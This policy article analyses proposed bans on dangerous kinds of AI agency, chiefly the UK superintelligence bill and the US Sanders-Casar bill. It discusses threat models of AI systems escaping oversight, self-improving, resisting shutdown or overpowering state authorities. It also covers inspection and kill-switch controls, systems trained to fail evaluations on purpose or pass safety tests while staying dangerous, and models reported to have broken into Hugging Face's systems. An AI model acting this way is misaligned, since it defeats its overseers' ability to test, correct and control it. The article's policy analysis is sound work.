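# Banning kinds of AI agency as incompatible with human sovereignty, and what would make such bans enforceable

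## What it means to ban a kind of AI agency

Some lawmakers, scientists and campaigners want to outlaw certain kinds of artificial intelligence. They fear that a capable enough system, acting on its own, could permanently take decisions away from humans. Most rules on AI allow the product to be sold and tell companies how to test it, label it or answer for the damage it does. A ban prohibits a whole class of systems, so someone has to be able to tell which systems belong to it.

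One British bill would outlaw AI systems that could overpower the state. Inspectors enforcing such a law couldn't wait for proof, because a system would prove it had this ability only by overpowering the state. They would have to judge beforehand from indirect signs, such as how the system behaves in tests, how much computing went into it, or what its developers were working on. The ban's effectiveness would depend on how well these signs identify the prohibited systems.

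### Agency and sovereignty

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Agency is the degree to which a system holds goals, plans towards them and acts on them by itself.

It comes in degrees along several dimensions, which is awkward for anyone drafting a ban. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, decline to look for a canonical definition. The two, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, describe seven capacities that a system may have to a greater or lesser extent:

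- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having goals and spending resources on them
- attaching expected values to possible actions
- selecting and starting an action on that basis
- planning sequences of actions over time and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the gap between what it expected and what happened
- doing all of this without outside control

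A motion-sensitive light switch only responds to a stimulus in a fixed way, and few people would call it an agent. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and turns itself on when dust builds up scores low on these scales, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it has some claim to be called an agent. Today's AI agents score much higher, though in most cases a human still sets the end goal and the system works out the sub-goals and the plan.

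These scales have no natural point at which agency stops being harmless. A legislature that wanted to forbid "too much" agency would have to choose that point itself, on several scales at once. It would also be forbidding something people want. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way.

Bans on kinds of AI agency are meant to protect human sovereignty, the final authority of human institutions, including their power to overrule, stop or dismantle an AI system. In its narrowest sense, the term means the ability to switch a particular system off. It can also mean the state's power to command, so that no machine can defeat or ignore a government on its own territory. In its widest sense, it means people's power to govern themselves.

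A ban that protects one form of human sovereignty may do nothing for the others. An AI system might have a working off-switch but run so much of a country's administration that no minister would dare to use it. A government with full control of its AI systems could also use them to rule without its citizens' consent, which would increase the state's power to command while ending self-government.

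### Where a ban can draw the line

Drafters have at least five things to which they can attach a prohibition.

- What a system could bring about. The British bill works this way, since its test is whether a system could overpower the state.
- The system's traits or behaviour. The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) would rule out any design that lets a system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
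- The inputs that go into building it. One draft treaty would limit the computing power that developers may use for training, which regulators can count in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. Computing power here is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger.
- The research that leads to it. The Nobel laureates and other participants who adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, want no organisation to start fully automated recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems with no human in the loop) unless it can monitor the process and halt it.
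- The use that people make of it. The same declaration would never leave the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon to an automated system. The software itself could remain legal for other work.

Every choice of what to ban involves a tradeoff. People fear losing control of the state, but no inspector can observe that in time. An inspector can count chips, but this reveals little about what a particular system will do. A ban on a use is the most familiar kind of law, but it leaves the dangerous system in existence, so someone could still use it illegally.

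Wherever the line falls, the same questions apply, and they are the ones to put to each bill, treaty and precedent:

- Who has the authority to make the rule, and over whom?
- What exactly does it forbid?
- What evidence would show a breach?
- Who looks for that evidence?
- What follows when they find it?
- How can the definition change as the technology changes?

### Declaring and prohibiting

Prohibiting something is much harder than declaring that it must never exist, because a prohibition needs an authority that can make people obey even if they never signed the declaration. Four prominent appeals of 2025 and 2026 are declarations and bind no one.

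The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two civil society groups, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. It urges governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines for AI, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular red lines and leaves their definition to talks between scientists and diplomats, but it gives examples under the headings "uses" and "behaviors". The "behaviors" heading also covers capabilities. One example would prohibit developing or deploying systems *capable* of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. To enforce that, a regulator would have to show that a system has this ability, which it may never have used outside a test.

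For enforcement, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and audit, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In their account of progress, written before a UN meeting planned for July 2026, they list six workshops and contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries, which is still some way short of an agreement.

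In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, a single sentence that appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do the work safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of an institute newsletter soon afterwards. The statement itself does not define superintelligence or specify who would certify that scientists had reached a consensus.

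The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is longer, with 33 principles according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*. Its supporters are an unusual coalition that includes the conservative figure Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, faith groups and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). They repeat the demand to prohibit superintelligence and add the ban on "reckless architectures" quoted above. They also want off-switches for powerful systems and democratic support for major changes that AI brings to work and civic life, so their principles cover all three senses of sovereignty. In the coalition's own poll of 1,004 likely US voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. AFP reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House regard the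 institute's campaigns as doom-mongering that would slow innovation and hand the lead to China.

The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is mostly about nuclear weapons, and its demands on AI are more conditional. Its adopters accept automated self-improvement if someone can watch it and stop it. They call for a treaty against "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command systems. They also call for shared mechanisms, including ways for outsiders to verify compliance, that would allow a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. They don't specify what would count as reckless or as an adequate means of halting a system.

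### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

One principle in the Pro-Human AI Declaration is that nobody should grant AI systems legal personhood or design a system that would deserve it. On the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, which already includes corporations. Only the state can grant this status, so it can refuse on its own, but the ban on designing such systems applies to every laboratory.

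Several US states have acted on the easier demand. According to Liebman (2026), *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Idaho became the first state to deny personhood to AI in 2022, in a law that also covers nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), no "governmental entity", which is defined to include the courts and the Legislature itself, may grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it. AI is the first of eleven excluded categories, which also include weather and astronomical objects. Liebman notes that North Dakota legislators removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill and passed only a general definition of "person", though some counts include the state.

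Tennessee joined in April 2026 with a law that, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, a software program or any type of machine. The sponsors were concerned with a kind of human sovereignty. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they cite companies that had appointed AI systems as chief executives, and candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office.

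Other bills have made less progress or are still pending. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to Tony Rost's critique of these laws, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). The bill seems to have stalled, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a schools act as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in the 2025–2026 session, and the Missouri House's *HB 1746* would also declare AI systems non-sentient. A legislature can decide how its courts will treat a machine, but it can't decide whether the machine has experiences, which is a question of fact.

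These laws need almost no enforcement. If someone files a lawsuit in Utah in the name of an AI system, the judge enforces the law by declining to treat the system as a party. The state has nothing to search for, because the claimant has to come to the court. The law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists the penalties for Idaho's and Tennessee's laws as "N/A".

A company that builds a forbidden system has good reason to stay out of court. To enforce a ban on building, the state must find the laboratory, get inside, recognise the system and act before anyone uses it. The success of personhood laws is therefore weak evidence that a legislature could enforce a ban on superintelligence.

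Bans on AI personhood also achieve less than their sponsors may hope. An AI system without legal personhood can still direct a company that has it. Idaho's statute expressly preserves the status of corporations that state law already recognised (*Idaho Legislation*), and Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that the ban on AI personhood conflicts with the corporate personhood of companies operated through AI. The Oklahoma sponsor's stated concern was that firms would blame their software for accidents. California addressed that concern more directly in October 2025 with Assembly Bill 316, which prevents a developer whose AI has harmed a user from arguing in defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to Random Length News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025).

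Rost's main complaint is that none of the laws and bills he surveys provides for scientific review or has a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. He suggests a ten-year sunset, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI cognition has materially changed. Either would leave the present prohibition in place.

### Legal certainty and rules that miss their purpose

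Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know what the law forbids before they act. If nobody can tell what a ban covers, developers cannot know how to comply with it, and inspectors cannot show that someone has broken it.

Even the simplest bans attract this objection. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which seeks to overturn Utah's personhood law, calls the law "vague and unconstitutional on its face". The case was still pending in June 2026, according to Rost. New York ran into a similar problem in October 2026 with a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features, including flattery, in companion chatbots when they talk to children. Penalties can include shutting the chatbot down. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck says that several of the categories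 are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. An investigator in New York can at least read the chatbot's conversations, but there is no such record of a system overpowering a state.

The wording is no more precise for the gravest dangers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the thresholds that companies and governments have proposed for intolerable risk and found them largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift", meaning that a model significantly helps someone make a biological weapon, describes a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. Numbers solve only part of this problem. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but whether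 a given model could plausibly contribute to such an event remains a matter of judgment.

Tests do not remove the need for judgment either. A test can show that a system has some capability, as Jackson and colleagues explain, but it does not measure how likely or how severe harm would be. Both also depend on who uses the system and how well defended the targets are.

A clear rule can also miss its purpose by covering too much or too little. A ban on every system that acts towards a goal without supervision would outlaw robotic vacuum cleaners. If a ban covered only systems that score high on all seven of Chai and Railton's capacities, a developer could avoid it by removing one of them, for example by releasing a system that plans and acts well but learns nothing after release. The personhood laws have a smaller version of this problem. Utah's list excludes inanimate objects in general, although,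 as Liebman notes, the law already counts ships among legal persons.

A ban that covers too much can discourage activity it permits. Rost cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996, by which the US Congress stopped the Centers for Disease Control from spending money to advocate or promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but its funding fell by 96 percent and the shortage lasted 24 years, because institutions avoided work close to the prohibited area. A broad ban on AI agency might do the same to research on making agents safer. People who expect an irreversible loss of control may accept that harm, since they think a ban that misses one dangerous system has failed completely. People who think the danger is remote will mostly see the harm to research. Better drafting will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much error to tolerate and whether to err toward banning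 too much or too little.

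## The UK bill on systems that could overpower the state

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill has little chance of becoming law, but it is worth studying because its central definition is almost impossible to test, and the drafters tried to compensate with rules that inspectors could apply.

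### From a kill switch to a ban

Members of the House of Lords had called for such a ban months earlier. In a debate on 8 January, one peer urged the Government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened another debate by asking what plans ministers had for an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Government answered a similar question that month by saying that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether it is achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

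Sobel and ControlAI also campaigned for a narrower measure, an emergency "kill switch". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines a superintelligence as a system able to "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and destabilise relations between countries. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, he wanted a last-resort way to halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. The Government rejected the idea, according to a lawyers' note on Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

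Sobel introduced the full ban under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the Government a few minutes to argue for a bill of their own. At this stage a bill may consist of only a title and a summary, according to Parallel Parliament. The detail comes from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-section draft from May 2026. A legal summary from September, Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), gives the same definition as the May draft, except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities".

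More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Its second reading, the first full debate on the bill, was due on 13 November, but Sobel's bill is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for that day. It is not listed for 4 December either, so he has presumably postponed the debate. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was also due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI in November, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first in the Commons on that subject.

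### What section 3 covers

Section 3 of the draft defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they do their work. These authorities are the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police.

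Despite the name, this definition contains no measure of intelligence. A narrow hacking program that could cut off police and army communications might qualify, while a system that outperformed every scientist in the country would qualify only if it could also overpower one of the four authorities. The phrase "because of" also narrows the category, so section 3 would not cover a system that could do serious damage only in ways that left the army, the ministers, the intelligence services and the police in working order.

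The definition also does not require autonomy. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence was "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Yet section 3 would also apply to a system under somebody's command, such as a cyberweapon that obeyed a foreign general perfectly. The kill switch amendment included the word "autonomously" in its definition, but the bill does not. Leaving it out makes sense if the fear is that the state will fall, whoever causes it. But it means that the central prohibition bans a kind of power, and the drafters deal with agency only in the supporting rules.

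To assess whether a system could overpower an authority before it did so, inspectors could run it against replicas of government networks, test its skills one at a time, or stage exercises in which officials try to resist it. These methods would yield some evidence but wouldn't settle the matter, because the ability to overpower an authority depends on the authority as well as on the system. If the police repaired a flaw that let a system break into their networks, the same software might no longer meet the definition. A badly run upgrade to those networks could have the opposite effect and turn a lawful system into a banned one. Any ban defined by outcomes has some version of this problem. Here it would make the offences of deploying and operating a superintelligence very hard to prove, since a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that the system could defeat institutions it had never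 attacked.

### Whose authority counts

The four authorities are the parts of the state that command, investigate and use force. The list does not include Parliament, the courts or the voters, so the bill protects the state's power to command but does little directly for people's power to govern themselves.

It is reasonable to keep the list short, because a system that could defeat the army and the police could presumably defeat the courts as well, so the list covers the worst outcome. But a system could take influence away from Parliament without being able to defeat the army or the police. It could write the laws, brief ministers and answer voters' letters, and the police would notice nothing wrong. Section 3 includes the word "displace", but a system to which a department willingly handed its decisions would probably fall outside the definition, because it would do no obvious damage to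 national security.

The list also leaves a gap where the Government itself is the threat. Ministers could use a powerful AI system to evade the courts or rig an election without the system overpowering any of the four authorities. The prohibitions do bind the Crown, so a ministry could not lawfully build a system that met the definition. But the Home Secretary enforces the law, and would have to act against colleagues in the same Cabinet. The Home Secretary may delegate enforcement to a public authority but remains responsible for it.

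### The precursors

Because the definition of superintelligence can't be tested, the bill regulates three kinds of precursor that people can observe earlier.

The draft bill starts with resources. The Home Secretary must specify compute, which the draft defines as the capacity of chips and systems designed mainly to speed up AI work, and may add other measurable inputs. The draft sets no maximum, unlike international proposals to cap the compute used in a training run. It only requires suppliers to keep track of who has how much.

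The skills are four capabilities of an AI system that the drafters treat as signs that superintelligence is near:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm
- obtaining enough money, credit or income to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or procuring technologies that put the public or national security at substantial risk, such as biological weapons or robots that can injure people

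In each case the system must be able to do this "independently", which is the bill's test for agency. A system acts independently if human involvement is nominal, if people only supply resources and carry out the system's instructions, or if they otherwise lack meaningful control over the steps that matter. A system still counts as independent if a clerk approves every action without reading it. A developer cannot avoid the definition by adding a careful supervisor, because the test is whether the system *could* do the work without one.

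This is a much better test than section 3, since an evaluator can give a system a task, withhold help and see how far it gets. But it is too broad. An agent that runs an online shop and earns enough to rent its own servers arguably has the financial skill, and an AI system that designs driverless delivery vans might have the fourth. The manipulation skill is narrower, because the drafters excluded any opinion, expression or other conduct that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. That exclusion protects free speech, but it is also another way in which the bill leaves self-government unprotected, since a system able to change the political opinions of millions of people would fall outside the definition of the skill.

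The third kind of precursor is an "accelerant", a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The only accelerant the Home Secretary must specify is automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing, training or testing AI, or designing AI chips. The research counts as automated if the AI materially influences the aims, designs or methods and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage.

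The skills test for whether a system can hack independently disregards nominal human involvement, but this rule on research has no equivalent wording. That loophole might let a laboratory stay within the law by having an employee click to approve each stage, even if nobody there could follow what the AI was proposing. A court might refuse to treat those clicks as approval, but the draft does not instruct it to.

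The Home Secretary could add skills and accelerants by regulations that Parliament must approve, so the law could be updated without a new Act as technology changes. Section 3 would stay the same until Parliament amended it.

### How the offences work

Section 7 contains two development offences. The first is intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligence "or facilitate the development of" one. The second is engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either.

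The bill's scope depends mostly on the word "facilitate", which covers automated AI research and any work designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation would regard it, on the evidence reasonably available, as a meaningful increase in that system's capacity. It would therefore be enough for a prosecutor to show that the accused set out to make a system meaningfully better at, say, breaking into computers, without proving that any superintelligence exists or that any system could overpower the police. In practice, the law would ban improving the four skills and automating AI research.

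That solves the problem of proof, but it has drawbacks. Mondaq recounts that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, so some commercial systems evidently have the hacking skill already. The bill would outlaw work to improve that skill, but not the systems that already have it. Because the draft measures improvement against the system's own capacity, a small company could commit the offence by catching up with its rivals, without adding to the most advanced capability available.

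The recklessness offence has two parts. There must be a substantial risk that the activity could develop or facilitate a superintelligence, and the person must have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Section 8(2) makes the first part easier to prove. The court presumes that the risk was substantial if the activity has materially improved a listed skill or has a material connection with one. The draft doesn't specify what evidence would rebut this presumption. The prosecution must still prove the second part, but under section 8(3), breaking the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes is enough to show reckless disregard unless there is evidence to the contrary.

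Those precautions, which developers would have to follow day to day, must cover filtering training data, keeping training from rewarding the listed skills, and managing other abilities that could carry over into them. Ordinary programming ability carries over into hacking, so the last requirement would affect nearly every developer of advanced AI. The Home Secretary must first publish an assessment of the threats and explain why the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary, and must review it at least every six months. A court may also take account of precautions that a developer adds voluntarily, but not those meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence instead of preventing its development, such as a secure container for the system.

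### A security firm as an example

In a hypothetical case, a British company trains an AI agent to find security holes in its clients' software so the clients can fix them. The agent attacks copies of the software on the company's own machines, with the clients' consent. It breaks into 20 of 100 test systems at the start of training and 60 at the end.

The agent is clearly an AI system, which section 2 defines as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. The definition of the hacking skill concerns what the agent is able to do, so the company could not rely on its clients having authorised every attack. An agent that breaks into a copy of a program could probably break into the original. If it can do so without meaningful human direction, it has the skill, even if an engineer checks each report before a client sees it. The company would have a better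 argument if the agent only read code and pointed out suspicious lines, because the agent would not be gaining access to anything.

An expert would surely regard the step from 20 to 60 as a meaningful increase. The company intended that increase, so its training was designed to materially improve a listed skill. Section 7 counts that as facilitating superintelligence, even though nobody at the company had superintelligence in mind. The company has probably broken the precautions as well, since it rewarded the agent for successful break-ins and the precautions must include measures against doing that. It could plead a "reasonable excuse" for that breach, which the draft does not define.

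Under section 7(3), a person accused of the intentional offence cannot rely on the benefits they hoped for, on having followed an industry code of practice, or on the work having been a sideline to other research. Section 22 has a separate defence for individuals, who must show that they did not intend to do such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who spent months training the agent to break in could hardly show any of this. The engineer could not use the self-reporting scheme either, because it is for accidents and the training was deliberate.

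Under the current text, the company has no good defence, and its engineers could in principle go to prison for life. A prosecutor might well decline to bring the case, and a judge would have to consider what the accused had done to limit the risk. But neither the company nor its investors can plan around the hope that nobody will enforce the law. The Government's own AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, would face the same prohibition if it trained an agent to attack more effectively in order to measure the danger. The draft contains no licence or exemption for defensive work. Adding one would be the simplest repair, though whoever issued the licences would have to distinguish defenders from attackers posing as defenders.

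### Finding a breach and stopping it

Enforcement begins with the suppliers of compute. The Home Secretary may designate suppliers, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. Each designated supplier must keep a register of its customers, recording how much compute each one receives and, so far as the supplier knows, what it is for. Every supplier, designated or not, must report any customer it suspects of using its compute for an offence. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. The scheme is limited because customers can lie about their purpose, and a supplier can more easily see how heavily its chips are being used than what they are being used for.

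Inspectors could then carry out challenge inspections, a practice that comes from arms control. They could enter business premises at a reasonable time if the occupier has monitoring duties, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a development or automated-research offence. They could copy records, demand explanations and require access to the company's AI systems. They could also test a system without letting the company watch, and forbid the company to keep or reveal the detailed results. Secrecy matters because a developer that knew the questions could train its system to fail them on purpose, or to pass a safety test while remaining dangerous in other ways. But secrecy also makes the results hard to challenge, and the draft does not explain how a company could dispute in court a test it was not allowed to see.

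The draft does not authorise entry by force. Obstructing an inspector is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years, so a developer who could face a life sentence for what an inspection might reveal would have good reason to refuse entry.

If the inspectors find cause for alarm, the Home Secretary can stop the work before any trial in two ways. A suspension notice can halt an activity or the use of particular equipment. To issue one, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. An emergency direction can do the same even where nobody has broken the law. The Home Secretary need only reasonably believe that a listed skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that puts national security at material risk, and that the direction is necessary. The direction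 lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons. Of all the powers in the bill, this one comes closest to letting the government act in time, because it relies on skills that evaluators can measure and doesn't require a finding that the system meets section 3.

The heaviest penalties come after conviction. An individual can receive up to life imprisonment for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or for automated AI research. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further daily fine if the offence continues. The court must also order the forfeiture and destruction of the models, data, code and hardware involved, including every copy, unless investigators need them as evidence. A British court can order the destruction of copies on a foreign server, but it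 has no inspectors there to confirm that they were destroyed.

Much of the scheme depends on people inside the companies reporting problems. The bill would require the Home Secretary to create, within six months of it becoming law, one system that protects companies and employees who report accidental results and another that protects whistleblowers. But the offences would apply after three months. For up to three months, then, a researcher who discovered that a model had unexpectedly learned to hack could face prosecution and have no protected way to report it.

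### Acting alone

The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but under the draft an activity qualifies if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work happens there. The law would therefore cover a London laboratory that rented chips in Texas if its staff designed and managed the training from London. It would not cover the laboratory if the staff moved to Texas as well. It probably would not cover a foreign company that ran a superintelligence entirely on foreign servers, even if the system were powerful enough to attack Britain from there.

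Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every country and that only a worldwide prohibition can prevent it. He presents the British bill as a start, because it would also require the Government to lead the effort for an international ban. Under the draft, the Home Secretary would have to seek such an agreement, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year, and report to Parliament annually. The Home Secretary would also have to plan for a superintelligence appearing at home or abroad, and rehearse those plans every six months.

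Sobel claims only that the bill would compel the Government to reckon with the threat. He wants ministers to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to begin talks, and he thinks every delay makes the danger harder to control. He also argued in the Commons that Britain cannot be "truly sovereign" if it allows anyone to develop such a threat.

A government that had banned the work at home would be asking others to accept only what it had accepted itself, and it could offer them tested definitions and inspection methods. A British law would also have some practical effect, because Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, has its headquarters in London. But the argument for acting first depends on other governments following. If they did not, Britain would have driven some developers abroad and gained protection only from those that stayed.

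It would also have barred the company in the example from training its agents to find security holes before attackers abroad, who would be free to improve theirs. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Restricting defenders is a stronger objection than the general complaint that regulation slows innovation, because it concerns the security that the bill is meant to protect.

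The Government has refused to back the bill since the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the Government did not consider a ban the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In May the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told MPs that the Government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). Such regulation controls what people do with AI systems but does not limit what developers may build.

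By the end of November ministers sounded much closer to Sobel about the danger. The AI Security Institute had written to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warns that AI systems able to build themselves without human control would bring the world to a dangerous tipping point. Such systems are close to what the bill prohibits as an accelerant. He proposes an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on the principle that humans must always keep control. Its four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but none forbids a kind of system. The first does require that people can step in when an AI system goes wrong, and ministers would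 need some legal power to do that. The bill's emergency direction is an obvious candidate, since Parliament could adopt it without accepting section 3 or creating any of the development offences.

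## The US bill on systems that match human intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill in Washington five days before Sobel introduced his in London. Their bill compares AI systems with people and bans those that outperform them, whereas the British draft defines superintelligence without mentioning intelligence.

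When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the public could read only their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which described the bill as "forthcoming". The two lawmakers introduced it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it had no number yet that day.

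The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors hoped Democrats would make it a priority if they won both houses in the November elections. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, because any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 lapses.

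### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of "advanced" AI. A system counts as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded that figure, so the pause would stop new work at every leading laboratory. Casar stressed that the pause would not stop all AI.

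The breach of Hugging Face in July prompted the bill. Sanders's office presents the pause as a way to make companies keep their promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each said they would stop or delay development if their systems became too capable for their safeguards.

The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on whoever does the staffing. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules, and a Senate that supported it could prolong it by refusing to confirm them.

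After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle, with scientific advice from an independent board. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The British draft has no licences, so the security firm in the earlier example could apply for permission in the United States but not in Britain.

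Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A company can't treat that as a running cost, as it might a fine. But dissolving a company does not get rid of its models. Creditors and shareholders normally receive whatever the company owned, and its most valuable asset might be the banned system, so destroying the system matters more for public safety than dissolving the company.

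### Two definitions of superintelligence

Under the summary of 3 September, a system is a superintelligence if it meets either of these tests:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

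The sponsors narrowed the first test within three weeks. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines a superintelligence as a system that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains. The old wording described what most people in the field call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals human reasoning. A Senate bill of July 2025 defined AGI in almost the same words, as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50 (2025). The new test is still easier to meet than the usual definition of superintelligence, since a system slightly better than people in just over half of all domains would pass.

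The phrase "can easily be modified" extends the first test from what a system does to what someone could make it do. Developers train their models to refuse certain tasks, but anyone with a copy of a model can often undo that training cheaply. A model can also become more capable when someone connects it to better tools or gives it more time to work. The word "easily" doesn't specify who makes the change. A modification that takes OpenAI's engineers an afternoon might be beyond any of its customers. A lawful model could also become unlawful as soon as an outsider published a new technique. The shorter definition of 23 September omits the phrase.

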